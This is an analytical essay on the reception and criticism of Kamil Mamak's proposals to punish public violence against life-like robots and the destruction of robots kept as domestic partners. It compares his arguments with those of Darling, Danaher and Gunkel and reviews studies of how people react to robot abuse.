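# Reception and criticism of Kamil Mamak's work on crimes against robots

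## What Mamak proposes and how he argues for it

Kamil Mamak is a criminal lawyer and philosopher who argues that the law should punish some mistreatment of robots even if robots feel nothing. He works at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków and the University of Helsinki and holds doctorates in both law and philosophy, according to his university profile (Behaviour in Crisis Lab, *Kamil Mamak*).

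Robots already have some legal protection as property. Smashing another person's robot is an offence, just as smashing their car or laptop is. In *Robotics, AI and Criminal Law*, Mamak (2024) seeks to justify a further offence with a reason to protect robots that does not depend on ownership, and he finds it in how people experience them.

Mamak's proposals for new law include making violence against life-like robots in public places a petty offence and making it a crime to destroy a robot that somebody lives with as a partner. He also wants special protection for police robots on duty. None of his arguments for these proposals rests on a wrong done to the robot itself.

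### Four routes to moral status

A ban on violence against robots would be easy to defend if robots were moral patients, meaning beings that can be wronged. Mamak reviews four ways of arguing that robots deserve moral consideration.

The most familiar approach is based on a robot's inner properties, such as consciousness or the capacity for pain. Hardly anyone denies that a robot with the right properties would deserve protection, and Mamak cites the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who argued in 1964 that what a thing is made of should not decide whether it deserves protection. But philosophers disagree about which properties count, and nobody has a reliable way to check a machine for them. Mamak thinks current robots seem to lack them.

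Another argument relies on indirect duties, which concern one thing but are owed to someone else. Immanuel Kant held that a man who has his dog shot when it can no longer work does the dog no wrong, but damages his own kindness, which he has a duty to other people to maintain. Some writers apply the same reasoning to robots.

In virtue ethics, by contrast, an act matters for what it reveals about the person who does it, whether or not it affects how that person later treats people or animals. Mamak quotes the philosopher Robert Sparrow: "Viciousness towards robots is real viciousness." On the relational approach, which Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel defend, a thing's moral status comes from how we relate to it, not from its internal properties.

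Mamak accepts that any of the four routes could justify a ban in theory, but he objects on practical grounds. The properties route has wide support, but no robot clearly qualifies under it. The other three might cover robots that exist today, but too few people accept them, and he finds it hard to imagine legislators acting while the experts are this divided. He also draws on Bartosz Brożek and Marek Jakubiec, who warned, when writing about making machines legally responsible, that a law that clashes with how ordinary people explain behaviour will remain law but never work in practice.

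This is a forecast about politics, not a refutation of any of the four views. Mamak concedes that policymakers sometimes ignore philosophy and could legislate tomorrow. Still, the forecast is why he wants an argument that a legislator could accept without an opinion on what robots are.

### The argument from public morality

Mamak's solution, set out in a 2022 journal article, is to ask whether the law should ban *public* violence against robots. The justification for a ban then rests on public morality, the shared standards of conduct in public places that indecency laws protect, rather than on the moral status of robots.

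Mamak's argument starts from the observation that people dislike watching someone attack a robot. Videos of people kicking and pushing Boston Dynamics robots caused such a stir that someone asked PETA, the animal rights organisation, to intervene. When vandals in the United States destroyed hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot that had travelled through several other countries, the media covered the story. Mamak observes that they do not cover the destruction of a toaster. He also cites experiments on empathy with robots. His argument requires only that people react this way, whether or not they are right to.

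Next comes Polish law, which distinguishes crimes from contraventions, petty offences less serious than a crime. Three of its prohibitions interest him:

- Article 140 of the Code of Contraventions punishes indecent acts in public, such as public nudity.
- Article 141 punishes indecent words, advertisements and drawings in public places.
- A 1982 act on alcoholism forbids drinking in public places, except where the drinks are sold for consumption on the spot.

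Anyone may go naked, swear or drink at home, but these acts are unlawful in public because other people have to see or hear them. The Polish Supreme Court took a similar view in 1992, when it described an indecent act as behaviour that departs sharply from accepted norms for its time and place and so causes widespread disgust, anger and indignation. Mamak traces the idea that public space deserves its own protection to Cesare Beccaria, the eighteenth-century Italian writer on punishment, who listed disturbances of the public peace among the basic kinds of crime.

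Finally, Mamak argues from coherence that if the law protects passers-by from harmless but upsetting acts, and violence against robots is such an act, the law should treat it the same way. In *Mistreatment of robots*, a chapter of the book, he repeats the comparison with drinking and nakedness and says that the ban would be "not for the sake of robots but for the sake of humans".

This neat argument avoids the question of moral status, but Mamak does not discuss a difficulty raised by the Supreme Court's definition. If kicking a robot dog in a town square causes widespread disgust and indignation, it already looks like an indecent act, and a prosecutor could try Article 140 without any new provision. If it does not, it resembles public nudity less than the argument requires. Mamak could answer that a specific provision would tell people more clearly what they may not do. That is a decent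 reason to have one, though the new offence would then clarify the law rather than fill a gap in it.

Mamak considers some objections to his own proposal. One is that the state could simply teach people that robots do not suffer. He replies that the discomfort does not seem to come from ignorance, since people who know that a robot has no inner life may still feel for it. Another is that spitting and screaming in public also bother people, yet the law mostly does not punish either. He replies that violence against robots is a new problem that may grow as robots come to look more like animals and people. Although this explains why lawyers might discuss robots now, it does not explain why coherence should require a ban on kicking robots but not on spitting.

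### The draft provision and four cases

Mamak's draft provision reads, in full, "Whoever publicly treats life-like robots violently shall be subject to punishment." Several of its limits come only from his commentary and the general rules of criminal law.

The act must be intentional, so a person who stumbles into a robot commits no offence. Artistic violence is exempt even when deliberate. The robot must have a body, because Polish lawyers generally understand public places as physical ones. It must also be "life-like", Mamak's term for an embodied robot that looks like a human or an animal. Its intelligence and purpose do not matter. Kate Darling, a researcher on human-robot interaction, had proposed protecting "social" robots, but Mamak thinks that bystanders often cannot tell a robot's social role until after the attack, whereas they can judge its appearance at once. A sophisticated robot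 that looked like a stone or a loaf of bread would get no protection, since few people would feel anything when someone kicked it.

The penalty would be a reprimand or a fine. Mamak stresses that offenders would not go to jail or get a criminal record. This is part of his answer to the charge of overcriminalisation, the use of criminal law for conduct that does not warrant it. However, the draft provision does not specify a penalty, and Article 140, its nearest model, allows detention. A legislature would therefore have to deliberately limit the penalty to a reprimand or a fine.

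Monash Lens' *Is it OK to kick a robot dog?* (2023) discusses a young woman who kicked Stampy, a "bionic quadruped", hard in the head. If such a kick in the street left no damage, property law would have little application, but Mamak's provision would apply because the act is public and deliberate and the machine is shaped like an animal. The provision also applies regardless of who owns the robot. Under the draft's wording, a man who beats his own robot dog in a park commits the offence, even if he damages only his own property.

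The same Monash Lens article says that, as robots increasingly spy on people and police them, some hostility towards robots in shared spaces may be a sign of a healthy democracy. This point is about attitudes to robots in general and isn't directed at Mamak, but it is awkward for his ban. His draft exempts artists but not protesters, and a person who kicks a surveillance robot could well be protesting.

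The provision would not apply to the same kick if it happened in a living room with the curtains drawn. Mamak says explicitly that the law should not ban private violence against robots. He departs here from the indirect-duty tradition, because if the worry were that cruelty to robots makes people cruel, cruelty at home would matter at least as much as cruelty in the street. Damaging someone else's robot would remain a property offence wherever it happened.

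The third case is one of Mamak's own examples. In California in 2019, a drunk person knocked over a K5, a security robot made by Knightscope, and kicked it repeatedly. *Wired* covered the episode under a headline saying that citizens should of course be allowed to kick robots, and Mamak introduces his article as a defence of the opposite view. The K5 is a tall, smooth cone on wheels, with no face or limbs, and looks like neither a person nor an animal. On a plain reading of "life-like", the offence Mamak drafts would not cover this attack, even though it is one he uses to open his argument.

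Mamak does not comment on this mismatch, and he cannot easily repair it. He could stretch "life-like" to cover any robot that moves about by itself and that people feel for. But the test would then depend on witnesses' reactions, and he would lose the advantage he claims over Darling, that anyone can tell beforehand which robots the law protects. He could instead accept that the K5 is not covered. This would keep the test clear, but he would have to concede that *Wired* was right about this robot, at least where the attack does no serious damage.

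The provision clearly does not cover abuse of a chatbot, however vile the messages, because a chatbot has no body. Mamak admits that some of his reasoning would also support protecting virtual agents, and says this could change if the law began to treat virtual spaces as public places. He also excludes scenes of violence shown on a big screen in a public square, although they might upset bystanders just as much. A person who shouts obscenities at a chatbot on a crowded tram may already break Article 141, but because of the other passengers rather than the chatbot.

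### Moral side effects

Although the ban does not depend on the moral status of robots, Mamak expects it to affect how people think about that status. He calls these consequences "moral side effects" and describes two.

If people obey the law Mamak proposes, life-like robots would gain some protection in public places, even though the legislator's concern is passers-by. Mamak considers this protection very limited but a possible starting point for more. He compares it with the patchy protection of animals, under which a farmer may be punished for mistreating a cow but may still kill the same cow for meat.

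The other is a change in public morality. Law can shape moral opinion as well as reflect it. Mamak's examples are rape within marriage and the special protection of children, where legal theorists credit the law with helping people see a wrong that many had overlooked. A ban on public violence against robots might likewise lead people to think robots matter for their own sake, which could later make it easier to pass laws that protect them as moral patients.

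Mamak admits that this gives his opponents an argument. Someone who thinks robots should stay outside the moral circle, as the computer scientist Joanna Bryson does, could accept everything he says about upset witnesses and still oppose the ban because of where it might lead. This weakens the main appeal of his proposal, which is that the law can be justified without relying on robots' moral status. Legislators also have to consider the law's consequences, and by his own account the question of moral status returns when they do. His argument also risks circularity, which he does not mention. If the ban teaches people to be more disturbed by violence against robots, it will have partly produced any later evidence that they are disturbed.

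### The book and the proposal on love-like relationships

The ban takes up one of the eight chapters of *Robotics, AI and Criminal Law*, a short open-access book published in 2023 with a 2024 copyright date. Mamak calls his approach phenomenological, meaning that it starts from how people experience robots, and he presents it as a complement to questions about what robots are. After an introduction and a chapter on moral status, the book covers robots that resemble humans, mistreatment, sex robots, relationships, religion and police robots.

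Some of these chapters apply existing law to odd situations. In *Robots as humans*, Mamak considers an attacker who means to hurt a person but hits a robot by mistake, which the law may punish as an attempt at an impossible crime. He also considers robots that count as part of a person's extended mind, so that an attack on the robot is also an attack on its user. Elsewhere he proposes new law. In *Police robots*, he argues that an attack on a police robot is an indirect attack on the police and the state, and he wants such robots to have special protection while they perform official duties, as officers do. This might cover a K5 working for the police, but not one guarding a shopping centre.

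The proposal on love goes furthest beyond existing law. In *Relations with robots*, Mamak argues that the law should protect people who love robots, whether or not philosophers would call it true love. He had already made the case in an article about an invented couple, Inga and a robot called Otto, who have lived together for 40 years. Inga knows that Otto has no inner life. She eats and sleeps with him and calls him her partner, and her friends bring him presents. A guest kicks Otto to pieces while Inga screams at him to stop. The police tell her that nothing has happened under criminal law, because a 40-year-old robot is scrap metal.

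The ban on public violence would not help Inga, since the attack took place in her home. Property law is also inadequate, because in Poland whether damage or theft counts as a crime depends partly on the value of the goods, and an old robot may fall below the threshold. Mamak points out that the robot loses value every year while the relationship deepens. And if Otto were leased from a company, the company would normally decide whether to pursue the case, and it might not care.

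Mamak's draft therefore makes it a crime to destroy a robot that is a person's domestic partner, and it leaves the decision to prosecute to the bereaved partner. "Domestic partner" is an existing term in Polish criminal law. The Supreme Court held in 2016 that it requires simultaneous emotional, physical and economic ties, including a shared household. The destruction must be irreversible, so a robot that a technician can restore would not qualify. The attacker must also know about the relationship, so a burglar who wrecks Otto without knowing that Otto is Inga's partner commits only an offence against property. Mamak names no penalty. He says he wants official recognition that Inga has suffered a public wrong. He offers the text to start a discussion, not for immediate enactment, but he thinks a legislature could adopt the ban on public violence at once.

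Mamak collects cases where Polish law already protects a person's bond with something that has no inner life, to show that the idea is less strange than it sounds. It is a crime to offend religious feelings by profaning an object of worship, and courts do not consider whether the god exists. It is also a crime to profane a monument, even a worthless one. The closest parallel is Article 126 of the Code of Contraventions, which covers the destruction of things whose value is not monetary, such as the only photograph of someone's grandparents. It could plausibly cover Otto as well. Mamak objects that it makes the act only a contravention, so for Inga his proposal would mainly make it a crime, with the condemnation that goes with it.

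The term "domestic partner" fits less well than Mamak suggests. The Supreme Court was describing ties between two people, and in Inga's case all the feeling is on one side. Mamak deals with this by counting only the human's attachment, which is consistent with the rest of his view but changes the meaning of the term he borrows.

Mamak insists that none of this makes Otto a moral patient. The law protects a Ming vase more strictly than a supermarket pot, he says, and nobody concludes that the vase has moral standing. If robots did have moral status, he would find the provision redundant and even degrading, since it would protect them only as somebody's beloved. In *Whether to Save a Robot or a Human*, he also holds that human life is the highest value the law protects, and that a person who let someone die to spare a robot could be committing a crime.

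The book's subtitle, *Crimes Against Robots*, is misleading because the ban on public violence protects passers-by, the crime of destroying a partner protects the person left behind, and the special protection of police robots serves the police and the state. Sabine Gless, a professor of criminal law at Basel, opens her endorsement on the publisher's page by asking "Can you murder a robot?" and says that the book argues the case. Mamak's own account of Otto suggests otherwise. The guest wrongs Inga, and if she had died the week before, the law would have treated Otto like any other robot of the same make and age.

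## Mamak beside Darling, Danaher and Gunkel

Others suggested before Mamak that the law might protect robots that feel nothing. Ten years before his article on public violence, Darling (2012) asked in *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots* whether robotic companions might get something like the protection that animals have against abuse. John Danaher, a legal academic in Galway whose field is closer to Mamak's, made a tentative case in *Robotic Rape and Robotic Child Sexual Abuse* for using the criminal law against people who simulate these acts with robots. He later defended a theory of which robots have moral status. Gunkel asks the broadest question in *2020: The Year of Robot Rights*, which is whether robots can and should have rights.

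None of these writers relies on the claim that today's robots feel pain. They differ on most other points.

| | Why protect robots? | Which robots? | Against what? | By law or by morals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamak's public ban | Violence against them upsets people in public places | Life-like robots | Deliberate violence in public | Law, as a petty offence |
| Darling | People grow attached to them, and cruelty may carry over to living things | Social robots | Mistreatment, on the model of animal abuse | Law, if society comes to want it |
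| Danaher on moral status | They behave like beings that have moral status | Any robot that behaves in this way | Whatever would wrong such a being | Morals |
| Danaher on sex robots | The acts damage the user's character or wrong the public | Human-like sex robots | Simulated rape and child sexual abuse | Criminal law |
| Gunkel | Moral status may come from how people relate to them | Left open | Depends on the right in question | Both, with the answer left open |

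### Darling and the animal model

Darling's argument starts from anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human traits, such as feelings, to things that may lack them. People do this with robots that move by themselves, even when they know how the machines work. Students at MIT put up a curtain between themselves and Kismet, a robot with facial expressions, because its face distracted them. In another case, a mine-clearing robot modelled on a stick insect lost a leg with every mine it stepped on, until an American colonel called the test inhumane and stopped it.

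Darling then notes that many Americans oppose killing horses for meat but accept the slaughter of cows, although no biological difference justifies the distinction. Campaigns to save whales attracted little interest until the public heard recordings of whale song. She reasons that if people protect animals partly because they relate to them, they may one day want to protect social robots for the same reason. Danaher's blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2019), describes reasoning from animals to robots as common among robot ethicists.

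Darling's case rests only partly on attachment. She also thinks that a small child who kicks a robot pet may treat a cat or another child the same way, and she extends Kant's argument about cruelty to animals to robots. The introduction to OneZero's interview with her, *How we treat animals will inform our future with robots*, describes her core insight as the danger that people will get used to mistreating humanlike robots.

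Darling considers only limited protections, and she is more tentative than Mamak. She expects that some people will ask for such laws and lists the questions legislators would then have to settle, such as how to define mistreatment and how much restricting what people may do with their own property would burden owners and developers.

One of Darling's examples is very close to what Mamak would ban. She imagines a child who sees older children "torture" a robotic toy in a playground and who has grown attached to a similar toy at home. For Darling, sparing the child this sight is one of several benefits. Mamak bases his ban entirely on the distress of witnesses, so it need not cover violence in private. A law modelled on animal abuse laws would also apply in the owner's home.

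Darling and Mamak also disagree about which robots to cover. Darling defines a social robot as a physical, autonomous agent that communicates and interacts with people on a social level. Mamak objects that bystanders may not recognise this social role in time. He bases this objection on a general requirement of criminal law, arguing in *Should violence against robots be banned?* (2022) that a prohibition's terms must make it fairly easy to tell what is forbidden. Defining the robots by appearance meets this requirement and also suits his justification, because people empathise particularly with robots that look like living things.

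This objection is stronger for robots in public places than for robots at home, because the people who have to judge a robot by its looks are mostly strangers. The owner of a Paro, a robotic seal used in nursing homes, knows what it is for, and Darling's law would apply to owners as well as strangers. Mamak's ban would cover only public places, so appearance is a sensible test for it, but he has not shown that social role would fail as a test in a wider law.

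Darling had already noticed that her definition might exclude robots that people care about even though nobody designed them to be sociable, such as the mine-clearing robot. Mamak's criterion would include that robot because it looks like an insect. A talking household robot shaped like a plain cylinder could count as social under Darling's definition but get no protection under Mamak's criterion. Neither test fully matches people's feelings, since Darling reports that people talk to their Roomba vacuum cleaners and feel grateful to them, though Roombas have no social purpose and don't look like animals.

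### Whitby and the spread of violence

In *Sometimes it's hard to be a robot*, Whitby called for a debate about the abuse of human-like machines and asked whether people may treat them in ways that would be wrong with humans. As Mamak reads him, Whitby wants limits because violence against robots could lead to violence against people, and he cites the alleged effects of violent video games as support. Mamak replies that many studies have looked for such effects without finding strong evidence of them.

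The reply weakens Whitby's analogy, but his conclusion could still be true, because hitting a physical robot may affect people differently from pressing a button on a controller. BBC Science Focus' *Robots are already with us* reports that the limited research on robots has produced no solid answer, and mentions that robots might instead be a healthy outlet for aggression.

Sweeney (2022), in *Why Indirect Harms do not Support Social Robot Rights*, criticises Darling's version of the claim. Darling points to laws in many American states that recognise a link between animal abuse and child abuse. Sweeney answers that aggressive people may harm both animals and children, so the correlation does not show that cruelty to animals makes anyone crueller to people. The same inference is even harder to make for robots, because people believe that animals feel pain but not that robots do.

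Mamak avoids this dispute. He admits that his view has some connection with Darling's version of indirect duties, but his ban would still be justified even if attacking robots had no effect on how anyone treats people. A published reply to Whitby, *Response to "Sometimes it's hard to be a robot"*, distinguishes between the person who acts, the robot, human third parties and the robot's designer. Whitby's fear about violence concerns what the person who acts may do next, whereas Mamak is concerned with third parties who are present at the time.

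### Danaher on moral status

Danaher argues in his theory of moral status, ethical behaviourism, that people should treat a robot as having moral status if it behaves like a being that has it. He focuses on behaviour because people can observe it. Mamak notes that his own approach also relies on what people can observe, but adds that Danaher is discussing moral, not legal, status.

Mamak also considers how a robot looks, whereas Danaher considers how it behaves. A humanoid robot standing motionless in a station hall would still be life-like for Mamak, but its behaviour would give Danaher no reason to grant it moral status. A robot that did not look life-like but acted for years like a loyal friend might qualify under Danaher's theory, yet kicking it in the street would not break the law Mamak proposes. Smids has argued against Danaher that a robot's design and nature matter as well. Mamak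 can accept this more easily than Danaher can, because he draws no conclusion about what the robot is owed.

### Danaher on sex robots

Danaher's earlier argument is a closer precedent for Mamak, since it concerns criminal law and assumes that the robots are not moral patients. It covers only "purely robotic" acts, meaning acts that make the user neither more nor less likely to do the same to a human being. Danaher uses two premises:

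- The criminal law may regulate morally wrong conduct even if that conduct has no harmful effects on other people.
- Purely robotic rape and child sexual abuse are wrong in a way that the criminal law may regulate.

He concludes that the criminal law may regulate these acts, and he allows that other considerations could outweigh the case for doing so.

The first premise is a form of legal moralism, the view that the immorality of an act can be a reason to punish it even if nobody is harmed. Danaher does not think this applies to every immoral act, and he says he sympathises with liberals who would restrict the criminal law to harm, the risk of harm and perhaps offence. He borrows two theories to support the premise but does not fully defend either. Steven Wall argues that the law may concern itself with moral character, because a good life requires self-respect and self-respect depends on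 character. Antony Duff argues that the law may condemn "public wrongs", immoral acts that call for a collective response and deserve public censure.

To support the second premise, Danaher adapts the work of Stephanie Patridge on video games, who argues that some images have a social meaning that no morally sensitive person can reasonably deny. She concludes that a player who enjoys a game about rape either wants the real thing or is insensitive to a serious social wrong. Danaher thinks this inference is safer with robots, because the user performs the act without a screen or fictional character in between.

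He also cites an experiment in which people found it very hard to smash a fake baby's head against a table or hit someone's knee with a fake hammer, even though they knew it would do no damage. He infers that people who enjoy the robotic acts either lack this resistance or have suppressed it. But actors and surgeons learn to suppress similar reactions without becoming worse people. So the experiment adds little by itself, and the argument depends mainly on the social meaning of the acts.

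Danaher also argues that if robots did make real abuse more common, the case for a ban would be stronger, but if they made it rarer, this benefit would outweigh the wrong. He expects the evidence to be inconclusive, like the research on pornography, and thinks that this might slightly favour a ban on rape robots, because the law can help to improve attitudes to consent. Mamak also expects the ban he proposes to change attitudes, but he treats this as a side effect, whereas Danaher counts it as a reason for a ban.

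The argument does not extend easily to ordinary violence. Danaher sees that an appeal to character might also justify criminalising people who "kill" robots for fun, but he does not commit to this and looks for something distinctive about sexual acts. Mamak does want to ban this kind of ordinary violence, so he needs a different justification.

### Public morality and legal moralism

Mamak bases his comparisons with nakedness, swearing and drinking on the discomfort of witnesses, although his appeal to public morality sounds like legal moralism. He does also say that the public regards violence against robots as morally wrong.

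This is closer to the view of Joel Feinberg, a philosopher of law who argued that preventing offence can sometimes justify a prohibition. BMJ's *Westworld, ethics and maltreating robots* (2020) had already applied Feinberg's idea to robots. It suggests there might be a case for banning public mistreatment of humanlike robots, because laws on offensive conduct aim to protect people from unwilling exposure to it, not to stop it altogether.

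A liberal who rejects Danaher's first premise could still accept Mamak's ban because violence against robots offends people. Mamak would then have to show that the offence is serious enough to justify a law, but not that kicking a robot is wrong. He does not clearly choose between the two justifications. Offence fits his proposal better because the ban covers only public acts, and an act that is wrong because of what it reveals about a person's character would be just as wrong in private.

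"Public" has two meanings here. For Duff, a wrong is public if the community should respond to it, wherever it happens, so Danaher can apply the idea to acts in a bedroom. Mamak's ban applies only in public places, so unlike Danaher, he does not have to address the problem that the police might need to monitor homes to catch users of sex robots. Danaher suggests that the law could target manufacturers and suppliers instead.

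In his work on love-like relationships, however, Mamak uses "public wrong" in Duff's sense. He wants the law to recognise the destruction of a beloved robot as a public wrong, even when it happens in a private home, as Otto's did. This proposal is closer to Danaher's argument than the ban is, although Inga is a human victim and Danaher's argument does not require one.

Some legislatures have already acted on part of Danaher's subject. Lintvedt and Sandvik, in *Robots*, a 2025 handbook chapter, report that Norway and the United Kingdom treat childlike sex dolls as child pornographic material under existing law, while Australia, Germany and Denmark have passed new laws against them. Legislators could do this without deciding whether a doll has moral status, which fits Mamak's forecast that they will act more readily if they can avoid that question. But the sexual abuse of children provokes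 much stronger and more widely shared revulsion than kicking a robot dog, so these laws are weak evidence that the ban Mamak proposes would pass.

Rivers's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Robots from Venus, robots from Mars* (2026), goes further than Danaher or Mamak. It offers a "politically liberal" argument for outlawing sexual violence against robots and proposes legal personhood for sexual robots, including rights against such violence. Danaher assumes that the robots in his argument are not persons, and Mamak's ban gives robots no rights. The abstract of the thesis does not mention Mamak.

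### Gunkel and the relational approach

Gunkel says he cannot answer whether robots should have rights, but he thinks the question deserves serious attention. Critics such as Abeba Birhane would rather discuss human welfare. Gunkel believes that people often confuse robot rights with human rights. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld divided rights into claims, powers, privileges and immunities, and a robot could have one of these without having every right that a human has. For example, two French lawyers, Alain and Jérémy Bensoussan, have proposed a right to privacy for domestic robots like Alexa in order to protect the family's data.

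Hohfeld's classification also clarifies Mamak's proposal. Mamak acknowledges that people might see a ban on violence against robots as a way of giving them rights. His ban creates a duty not to attack life-like robots in public, but its purpose is to protect passers-by. If anyone holds the corresponding claim, it is the passers-by or the public as a whole. The robot benefits without holding a claim, as an old building benefits from a law against demolishing it.

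Mamak agrees with the relational approach of Gunkel and Coeckelbergh that people respond to robots as more than mere machines, and he quotes Coeckelbergh on this point. But on the relational approach, how people relate to a robot can give it moral status, whereas Mamak treats their response only as a fact about human beings that the law may take into account, like embarrassment at public nudity.

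Mamak's ban therefore does not depend on the relational approach, or even on a relationship with the robot. A tourist who is upset to see a stranger beat a robot dog may never have seen the robot before, and she would be just as upset if Gunkel's theory were false. The approach is more relevant to Inga and Otto, because their relationship is the reason for the proposed crime, but even in that case Mamak wants to protect Inga.

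Gunkel could reasonably find Mamak's approach too cautious, though he has not made this criticism and his published comment on the book is full of praise. Gunkel calls the division of the world into persons and property arbitrary and thinks that robots challenge it. Mamak keeps the division, leaving robots as property but adding new limits on what people may do to them.

### How scholars have received Mamak's work

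That comment is one of three endorsements the publisher uses to promote Mamak's book. Gunkel calls the book "ground-breaking" and says its method "both challenges and revolutionizes existing property law". Sven Nyholm, a professor of the ethics of AI in Munich, praises Mamak's knowledge of legal theory and the philosophy of human-robot interaction. Gless admires how Mamak combines philosophical concepts and criminal law theory.

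Publishers print endorsements to sell books, and none of these three mentions a weakness or assesses a draft provision. The endorsements show that established scholars in philosophy and criminal law think the book is worth reading. Gunkel's remark about property law is hard to reconcile with the proposals, because Mamak leaves property law as it is and adds new offences.

Gunkel also co-edited a collection that includes Mamak's article on whether to save a robot or a human. In their introduction to the collection, *Should Robots Have Standing?*, Gerdes, Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2022) place the article after a study by Jaime Banks, who found that people can readily imagine robots benefiting or suffering from how humans treat them. They describe Mamak as examining how such concern for robots might conflict with the law, which usually puts human welfare first. This summary is fair, but the editors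 do not evaluate his argument or discuss the ban on public violence.

Lintvedt and Sandvik discuss the ban in only one sentence. They list it among strategies for protecting robots beyond property law and contrast it with legal personhood and moral rights for robots, which they call highly contested. They do not say whether they find Mamak's approach convincing. Just before that sentence, they write that any reason to treat a robot differently from property would rest on the idea that it is sentient or has rights of its own. Mamak's proposal depends on neither, so it is a counterexample, but they do not comment on the conflict.

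Other writers cite him more briefly. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, lists his article on violence among its references, alongside work by Danaher and Darling. Such a citation shows that researchers know the article but not whether they agree with it. A limited search found no full-length review of the book and no article that responds to Mamak by name. The critics whose arguments are most relevant to his proposed ban were mostly writing about Darling, Danaher or robot rights in general.

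## Whether human reactions to robots can justify a law

Mamak's proposed ban depends on the distress people feel when they see someone attack a life-like robot, and that distress may rest on a mistake. If the people of a village believed that oak trees feel pain when they are cut, and were horrified whenever a forester felled one, a sensible council would try to correct the belief rather than ban felling in public. If kicking a robot dog upsets passers-by because, at some level, they take it for an animal in pain, they are making the same mistake as the villagers, and the law should not reinforce it.

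Two of Mamak's own views strengthen this objection. He expects the ban to lead people to think that robots matter for their own sake, so the law would spread the mistake as well as accommodate it. He has also warned that sympathy for robots could lead to human deaths.

Mamak answers only a mild version of the objection, which is that the state could teach people that robots do not suffer. The critics who make stronger versions of it were writing about other people's arguments.

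### The animal analogy and the appeal to appearances

Johnson and Verdicchio wrote in 2018 that arguments from animals to robots "neglect the fundamental difference between animals and robots", which is that animals suffer. Flattery quotes them in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights* and replies that Kant's argument about the dog never relied on its suffering. In Flattery's view, habits of kindness respond to behaviour that looks like suffering, whether or not the suffering is real.

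Johnson and Verdicchio were attacking the kind of reasoning that Darling uses. Mamak does not need that reasoning, because he compares violence against robots with public nakedness and drinking. But the difference Johnson and Verdicchio point to also causes trouble for his comparison. People upset by a naked man in the street are right that he is naked, while people upset by someone kicking a robot may have misjudged what is happening. Johnson and Verdicchio do not draw this conclusion, but it is the most damaging use of their point against Mamak.

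Smids objected to Danaher that a robot's design and nature matter, as well as its behaviour. Applied to Mamak, the objection would be that a manufacturer chooses a life-like shell, often to produce feelings in people, and that the shell is no evidence of anything inside. Mamak can agree, but he still has to explain why the law should respond to feelings that a manufacturer can produce by adding a face.

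### Does knowledge remove the reaction?

Mamak's reply about education was that people who know a robot feels nothing are upset anyway, so telling them again will not help.

In support he cites a study in which people assigned punishment and responsibility to machines without attributing minds to them. This suggests that people can take a moral attitude towards a machine they believe has no inner life. But wanting to punish a robot is different from pitying one. A driver who kicks a stalled car does not think it has a mind either, and his anger is not evidence that people would object to the kick.

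Better evidence for Mamak's claim comes from workshops described by Flattery, who cites him as agreeing on this point. Darling let groups play with Pleos, which are robot baby dinosaurs, for about 45 minutes and then told them to destroy the toys. Everyone refused, although they did not believe that a Pleo could feel. But they had had time to grow fond of the Pleos, and other people were watching them, so a stranger passing an attack on a robot in the street might react differently.

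*Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes comments that are closer to a passer-by's reaction. After watching a video of a person breaking the legs off a six-legged robot, one participant wrote, "I did irrationally feel bad for it." Another felt a bit sad but said the robot had no feelings.

Mamak is therefore right that people can know the facts and still be upset, but education could make them less upset. To test this, an experimenter would have to explain to half the participants how the robot works and then compare how upset the two groups were.

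Even a feeling that survives education may be a poor reason for a law. Many people were once disgusted to see a black person and a white person holding hands, and no amount of disgust could have justified a ban. This is a familiar problem for laws based on offence, and Mamak needs to show that distress about robots deserves more respect than that disgust did.

Mamak's best answer may be that witnesses are upset by the attacker. In *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), many participants criticised the people in the videos instead of describing harm to the robot. One wrote that such conduct "does not make for looking like a decent human being". A person who thinks this has made no mistake about machines. She has seen someone enjoy acting like a bully, and her judgement of him may be correct.

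This would answer the anthropomorphism objection, but it would move Mamak closer to virtue ethics, which he considers too controversial to persuade legislators. He could reply that legislators need only recognize that people find such displays offensive, without judging the attacker's character. He would then need evidence that the displays are what upset people.

### What the studies measured

People can be upset by an act, or think it wrong, without wanting anyone fined for it. Evidence of discomfort supports a premise of Mamak's argument, but only evidence about whether people support punishment bears directly on whether the public would want his ban.

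Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, measured moral judgement using 16 clips from a Corridor Digital video. The company had filmed an actor and then replaced the actor with a computer-generated robot, so the same abuse was directed at a human in one version and at a robot in the other. Fourteen clips showed abuse, ranging from insults to gunfire, and two showed the victim fighting back.

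The researchers recruited 166 people online and kept 127 after excluding those who had seen the video before or found it unrealistic. Of these, 59 saw a human victim and 68 saw a robot. Participants rated each act on a seven-point scale from "forbidden" to "required". The abuse scored 2.40 on average with a human victim and 2.53 with a robot, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both scores lie between "unacceptable" and "frowned upon".

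This result reveals little about punishment. Participants gave much the same rating to attacks on a human being, some of which would be serious crimes, so a score of about 2.5 cannot distinguish acts that people want the law to punish from acts they merely dislike. Each participant also saw only one kind of victim, so nobody had to decide whether hurting a robot is as bad as hurting a person.

Bartneck and Keijsers offer two explanations for the result. Participants may have seen the robot as humanlike, or they may have thought bullying wrong whoever the victim is. The researchers favour the first explanation because participants judged a robot that fought back more harshly than a human who did so. But both of those clips showed aggression against people, so they cannot explain why participants condemned attacks on the robot. The researchers also did not tell participants that the robot felt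 nothing, so the study does not test Mamak's reply.

In *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, Lima, Kim and colleagues (2020) surveyed 1,270 online users in the United States about 11 rights that future robots and AI programs might have, including rights to life, privacy and payment. On average, participants opposed every right except protection against cruel treatment and punishment, which scored 0.171 on a scale from -2 to 2. A smaller survey of 164 people, chosen to represent the American population, showed a similar pattern.

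Support for protection against cruelty fell when the question called it a "right". Lima and colleagues infer that people reject cruelty to machines but do not see a right as a reasonable way to prevent it. This is encouraging for Mamak, whose ban gives robots no rights. But the score of 0.171 is only just above neutral, and the researchers did not ask whether anyone should be punished for cruelty. The overall results also did not differ between questions about robots and questions about AI programs. Mamak would protect only robots with bodies, and the survey provides no evidence that the public makes the same distinction.

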